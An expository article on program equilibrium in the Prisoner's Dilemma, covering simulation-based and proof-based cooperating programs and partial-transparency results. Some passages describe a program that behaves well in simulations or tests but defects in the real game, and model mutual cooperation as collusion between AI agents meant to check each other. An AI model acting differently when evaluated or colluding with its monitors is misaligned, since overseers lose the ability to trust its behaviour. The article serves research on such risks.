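FairBot defects if it finds no proof that its opponent cooperates, even if the opponent would have cooperated. Its proof-search budget may be too small, or its proof system may be unable to verify the opponent's checker. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that if the opponent is a large neural network, proving anything about its output may be impossible. But FairBot could still run the network and see what it does.

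### Running the opponent

The simplest such program runs its opponent and copies the result. Two programs of this kind never finish, because each runs the other, which runs the first again, and so on. Caspar Oesterheld's solution, in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), is to cooperate occasionally without running anything. The program is called ε-grounded FairBot, where ε is a small probability:

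```
GroundedFairBot(X):
    with probability ε:
        return C
    return X(GroundedFairBot)
```

When two of these programs meet, the first either cooperates at once or runs the second, which either cooperates at once or runs the first again. The chain of simulations ends when one program cooperates without running the other. At ε = 0.1, the average chain has nine simulations, and fewer than 1 in 30,000 chains reach a hundred. The last program in the chain returns C, the program that ran it copies the C, and so on back to the start, so both players cooperate with probability 1. This holds even if only one of them has an ε above zero.

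*Robust program equilibrium* compares the program to tit for tat, the repeated-game strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. For the program, the earlier rounds take place inside the simulation.

DefectBot can exploit ε-grounded FairBot, but only when the program cooperates without looking. At ε = 0.1, the standard payoffs give:

| ε-grounded FairBot's move | Probability | Its payoff | DefectBot's payoff |
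|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates without looking | 0.1 | 0 | 3 |
| Runs DefectBot and copies D | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| **Expected payoff** | | **0.9** | **1.2** |

A FairBot with a sound proof system would get 1 against DefectBot. With ε = 0.1, an ε-grounded FairBot gets 0.9 on average, because it sometimes cooperates unconditionally. DefectBot gets 1.2 on average but would have got 2 by cooperating. More generally, an opponent that cooperates with probability q gets 1.2 + 0.8q, so it does best by always cooperating. Two ε-grounded FairBots are therefore in equilibrium. This stops working if ε is above 1/2, because DefectBot's expected payoff, 1 + 2ε, is then more than 2. A very small ε makes the chains of simulations long, with an average of 99 simulations at ε = 0.01.

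ε-grounded FairBot doesn't use a proof system, so it has no axioms that could be false. Against ContradictionBot, it usually runs ContradictionBot's endless search for a contradiction and never returns an answer. This counts as defection if a missing answer is treated as defection. Against RejectBot, which exploited a FairBot that assumed its checker worked, ε-grounded FairBot gets 0.9 on average because it observes what RejectBot does.

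However, the opponent must not be able to distinguish a simulation from the real game. In the formal model it can't, because its input is the same in both. A program that could detect the difference, perhaps by reading a clock, could cooperate in every simulation and defect in the real game.

### When one player simulates and the other proves

Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, proves that ε-grounded FairBot and the ordinary FairBot cooperate. Let P be "ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with FairBot" and Q be "FairBot cooperates with ε-grounded FairBot". FairBot's proof system can prove each of these lines:

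1. □P → Q, because FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of P.
2. Q → P, because ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates without looking or copies FairBot's move.
3. □P → P, from lines 1 and 2.
4. P, by Löb's theorem.

FairBot finds the proof of P and cooperates, and ε-grounded FairBot copies it.

ε-grounded FairBot doesn't have to prove anything. FairBot's system has to prove two facts: that its own search will find a proof of P if there is one, and that the opponent cooperates if FairBot does. With only one proof system in the match, there is no second system to compare it with. The system doesn't have to be sound either, so the result holds for FairBots with any of the four systems in the earlier table of pairings, including the inconsistent one.

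The argument still requires a checker that *provably* accepts valid proofs, but that checker is now FairBot's own. If FairBot's code is so obscure that its proof system can't establish line 1, the argument fails even though the other player uses simulation. FairBot may then find no proof and defect, and ε-grounded FairBot will usually copy the defection.

P also has to be true whatever random choices the program makes. Oesterheld handles this by giving the program an infinite string of random bits as an extra input. For ε = 1/8, the program cooperates without examining its opponent if the first three bits are all 0. PA can then prove line 2 by considering two cases, strings that start with 000 and strings that don't. The proof doesn't require calculating a probability or showing that a chain of simulations ends.

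The proof for CIMCIC is even shorter. The conditional CIMCIC has to prove is line 2 with CIMCIC in FairBot's place, so the proof doesn't need Löb's theorem.

PrudentBot requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, but ε-grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. Oesterheld therefore changes the test to "defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ". The two programs then cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε, so at ε = 0.1, θ can be at most 0.9. The new test doesn't need PA+1 for ε-grounded FairBot, because running DefectBot quickly returns D and PA can prove the result without proving that a search fails.

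With that change, any two of FairBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and ε-grounded FairBot cooperate and are in equilibrium. The limit on ε is 1/2 with the standard payoffs and 2/3 with Oesterheld's slightly different ones.

Oesterheld mostly ignores proof budgets. ε-grounded FairBot does not have to write a proof, but in practice, against a program like DUPOC, it would have to run the opponent's entire, impractically long proof search to copy the result.

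### Three or more players

Simulation gets harder with more players. If a program runs both of its opponents, each of them runs two programs in turn, and the number of simulations can grow without bound. At ε = 0.1, Cooper and colleagues' bound implies that the simulations have at most a 1 in 9 chance of ever stopping.

One solution is for each program to pick a random depth before it simulates anything. At depth 0 it acts immediately. At any other depth, it simulates all the programs, giving them random numbers that put them at smaller depths. The depth decreases with each simulation, so the process ends. To keep the average running time finite, the programs also have to store and reuse results.

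If the programs share a source of random numbers, they can support almost any outcome, as long as each player gets more than the other players could limit them to by punishing them.

Without shared random numbers, each program picks its own depth, and the programs detect a deviation independently, so one may detect it while another doesn't. Suppose a player deviates with probability q and bases the decision on a random number that stays the same in every simulation. Each of the other programs then detects the deviation with probability at most q. Cooper and colleagues show that, apart from borderline cases, their programs can support an outcome in equilibrium exactly when no player gains from such a deviation.

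This doesn't prevent cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with the standard payoffs. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, whatever the other player does. Cooper and colleagues prove that when payoffs add up in this way, the programs don't need shared random numbers to support such outcomes.

Sharing random numbers does matter when punishment takes coordination. In one of their examples, three pirates get 10 gold pieces each if they all cooperate. The first pirate can get 14 by defecting, unless both of the others hire a lawyer, which leaves everyone with 9. If the other two detect the defection independently, sometimes only one of them will hire a lawyer. The first pirate can then get more than 10.6 on average by defecting three-quarters of the time, however the others respond. Programs that share random numbers can coordinate and make cooperation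 stable. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared random numbers, programs that use each other's code only by running it cannot do this unless they punish one another by refusing to halt.

### Whether the code read is the code that runs

Both FairBot and ε-grounded FairBot assume that the text they read is the program that will make the opponent's move. The rules of the game guarantee this, because the texts that players submit are the programs that run. Outside the game, it is a substantial assumption. Oesterheld told Filan (2026), in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, that a charity could publish the source code of the AI system that decides how much it donates to other charities.

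Suppose the charity publishes FairBot's code but runs DefectBot. Another charity's FairBot reads the published code, proves that the published program cooperates, and so cooperates itself and gets 0. Yet the proof is valid and its axioms are true. Its conclusion is also true, because the published program would have cooperated.

Soundness ensures that a proof about what a program does is correct, but not that the opponent is running that program. If the opponent runs a different one, a stronger proof system wouldn't help, and simulating the published program would give the same wrong answer. Evidence of which program is running has to come from elsewhere, such as an inspection of the computer. Levine notes that people, who have only partial access to each other's intentions, use contracts, treaties and audits to make their commitments credible.

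### Acting on a probability distribution

Duclaux and colleagues study programs that have only partial information about their opponent. Each program receives a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might be, instead of the opponent's code. A fixed rule, called a transparency map, assigns a distribution to each possible opponent. With full transparency, the distribution gives probability 1 to the actual opponent, and with no transparency, it is the same for every opponent.

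Their version of DUPOC has a caution level α between 0 and 1 and works as follows:

1. For each program in the distribution, it searches for a proof that the program cooperates with it.
2. It adds up the probabilities of the programs for which it finds a proof.
3. It cooperates if the total is at least α.

This agent can be exploited even if its proof system is sound. Suppose α is 0.8 and the distribution gives probability 0.9 to CooperateBot and 0.1 to DefectBot. The agent correctly proves that CooperateBot cooperates, so the total is 0.9. This is above α, so the agent cooperates. If the opponent is DefectBot, DefectBot exploits it.

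Raising α to 1 would prevent this as long as the distribution includes the real opponent. If the transparency map assigns probability 1 to CooperateBot when the opponent is DefectBot, even the most cautious agent cooperates with DefectBot.

Another gap is that each proof only covers what a program does when it knows for certain whom it is facing. In the actual match, the opponent also receives only a distribution, so it may not be confident enough to cooperate, even if it would cooperate when certain.

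### Changes that the opponent can't detect

Partial information supports cooperation only if it reveals something about how the opponent behaves. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has *undetectable deviations* if the player can always switch to a program that looks the same to the opponent but makes whichever move the player wants. They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the pure equilibria, in which neither player randomizes, have exactly the same outcomes as in the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that leaves only mutual defection:

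1. Suppose there is an equilibrium in which player 1's program cooperates.
2. Player 1 can replace it with a program that looks the same to player 2's program but defects.
3. Player 2's program receives the same distribution as before, so it makes the same move.
4. Player 1 therefore gains 1, whichever move that is. So the original pair wasn't an equilibrium.

The proof doesn't mention proof systems, so even sound ones can't restore cooperation here. The proof also doesn't extend directly to players who randomize between programs, because the replacement program is guaranteed to defect only when it receives one particular distribution, and an opponent who randomizes may produce several.

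Duclaux and colleagues give black-box testing as an example. If player 2 knows only how player 1's program behaves on a set of test inputs, player 1 can change the program's behavior on every other input without player 2 detecting it. Testing therefore deters defection only if the program can't distinguish the real game from a test. They connect this to the concern that AI systems may recognize when someone is evaluating them.

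### How much transparency cooperation needs

Duclaux and colleagues computed the equilibria for partial-information versions of their eight programs to see what happens between no and full transparency. The programs were CooperateBot, DefectBot, DUPOC, CUPOD and four that simulate their opponents. They used the same payoffs as in their full-transparency simulations, including 0 for mutual defection and −1 for being exploited.

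The distributions give more probability to programs that are similar to the actual opponent. For *behavioral* signals, two programs are similar if they make the same moves against most of the eight programs. For *syntactic* signals, they are similar if few edits would turn one program's code into the other's.

The transparency level is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes on average. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes 3 bits of information, so a level of 0.48 corresponds to about 1.4 bits. The researchers tested levels from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The table shows the lowest level at which full cooperation is an equilibrium:

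| Caution level α | Behavioral signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

More cautious programs need more transparency to cooperate. A DUPOC with α = 1 requires certainty, so it needs full transparency. At any lower level of transparency, the distribution assigns some probability to every program, including DefectBot, so this DUPOC always defects.

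Mutual defection is an equilibrium at every level of transparency, so reaching a threshold makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. In the researchers' population simulations, however, every run at or above the threshold reached full cooperation. Below it, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges of low behavioral transparency, where they cycled without settling.

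Duclaux and colleagues treat mutual cooperation as a model of collusion between AI agents that are supposed to check each other's work. The designer of such a system would want to keep transparency *below* the threshold.

The exact numbers apply only to these eight programs and these signals. They also depend on the assumption that DUPOC can't prove within its budget that certain searches fail. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation is still an equilibrium at high transparency, but there is no longer a single threshold. At the higher caution levels, this equilibrium also appears in some ranges of low transparency, disappears as transparency increases, and then returns.
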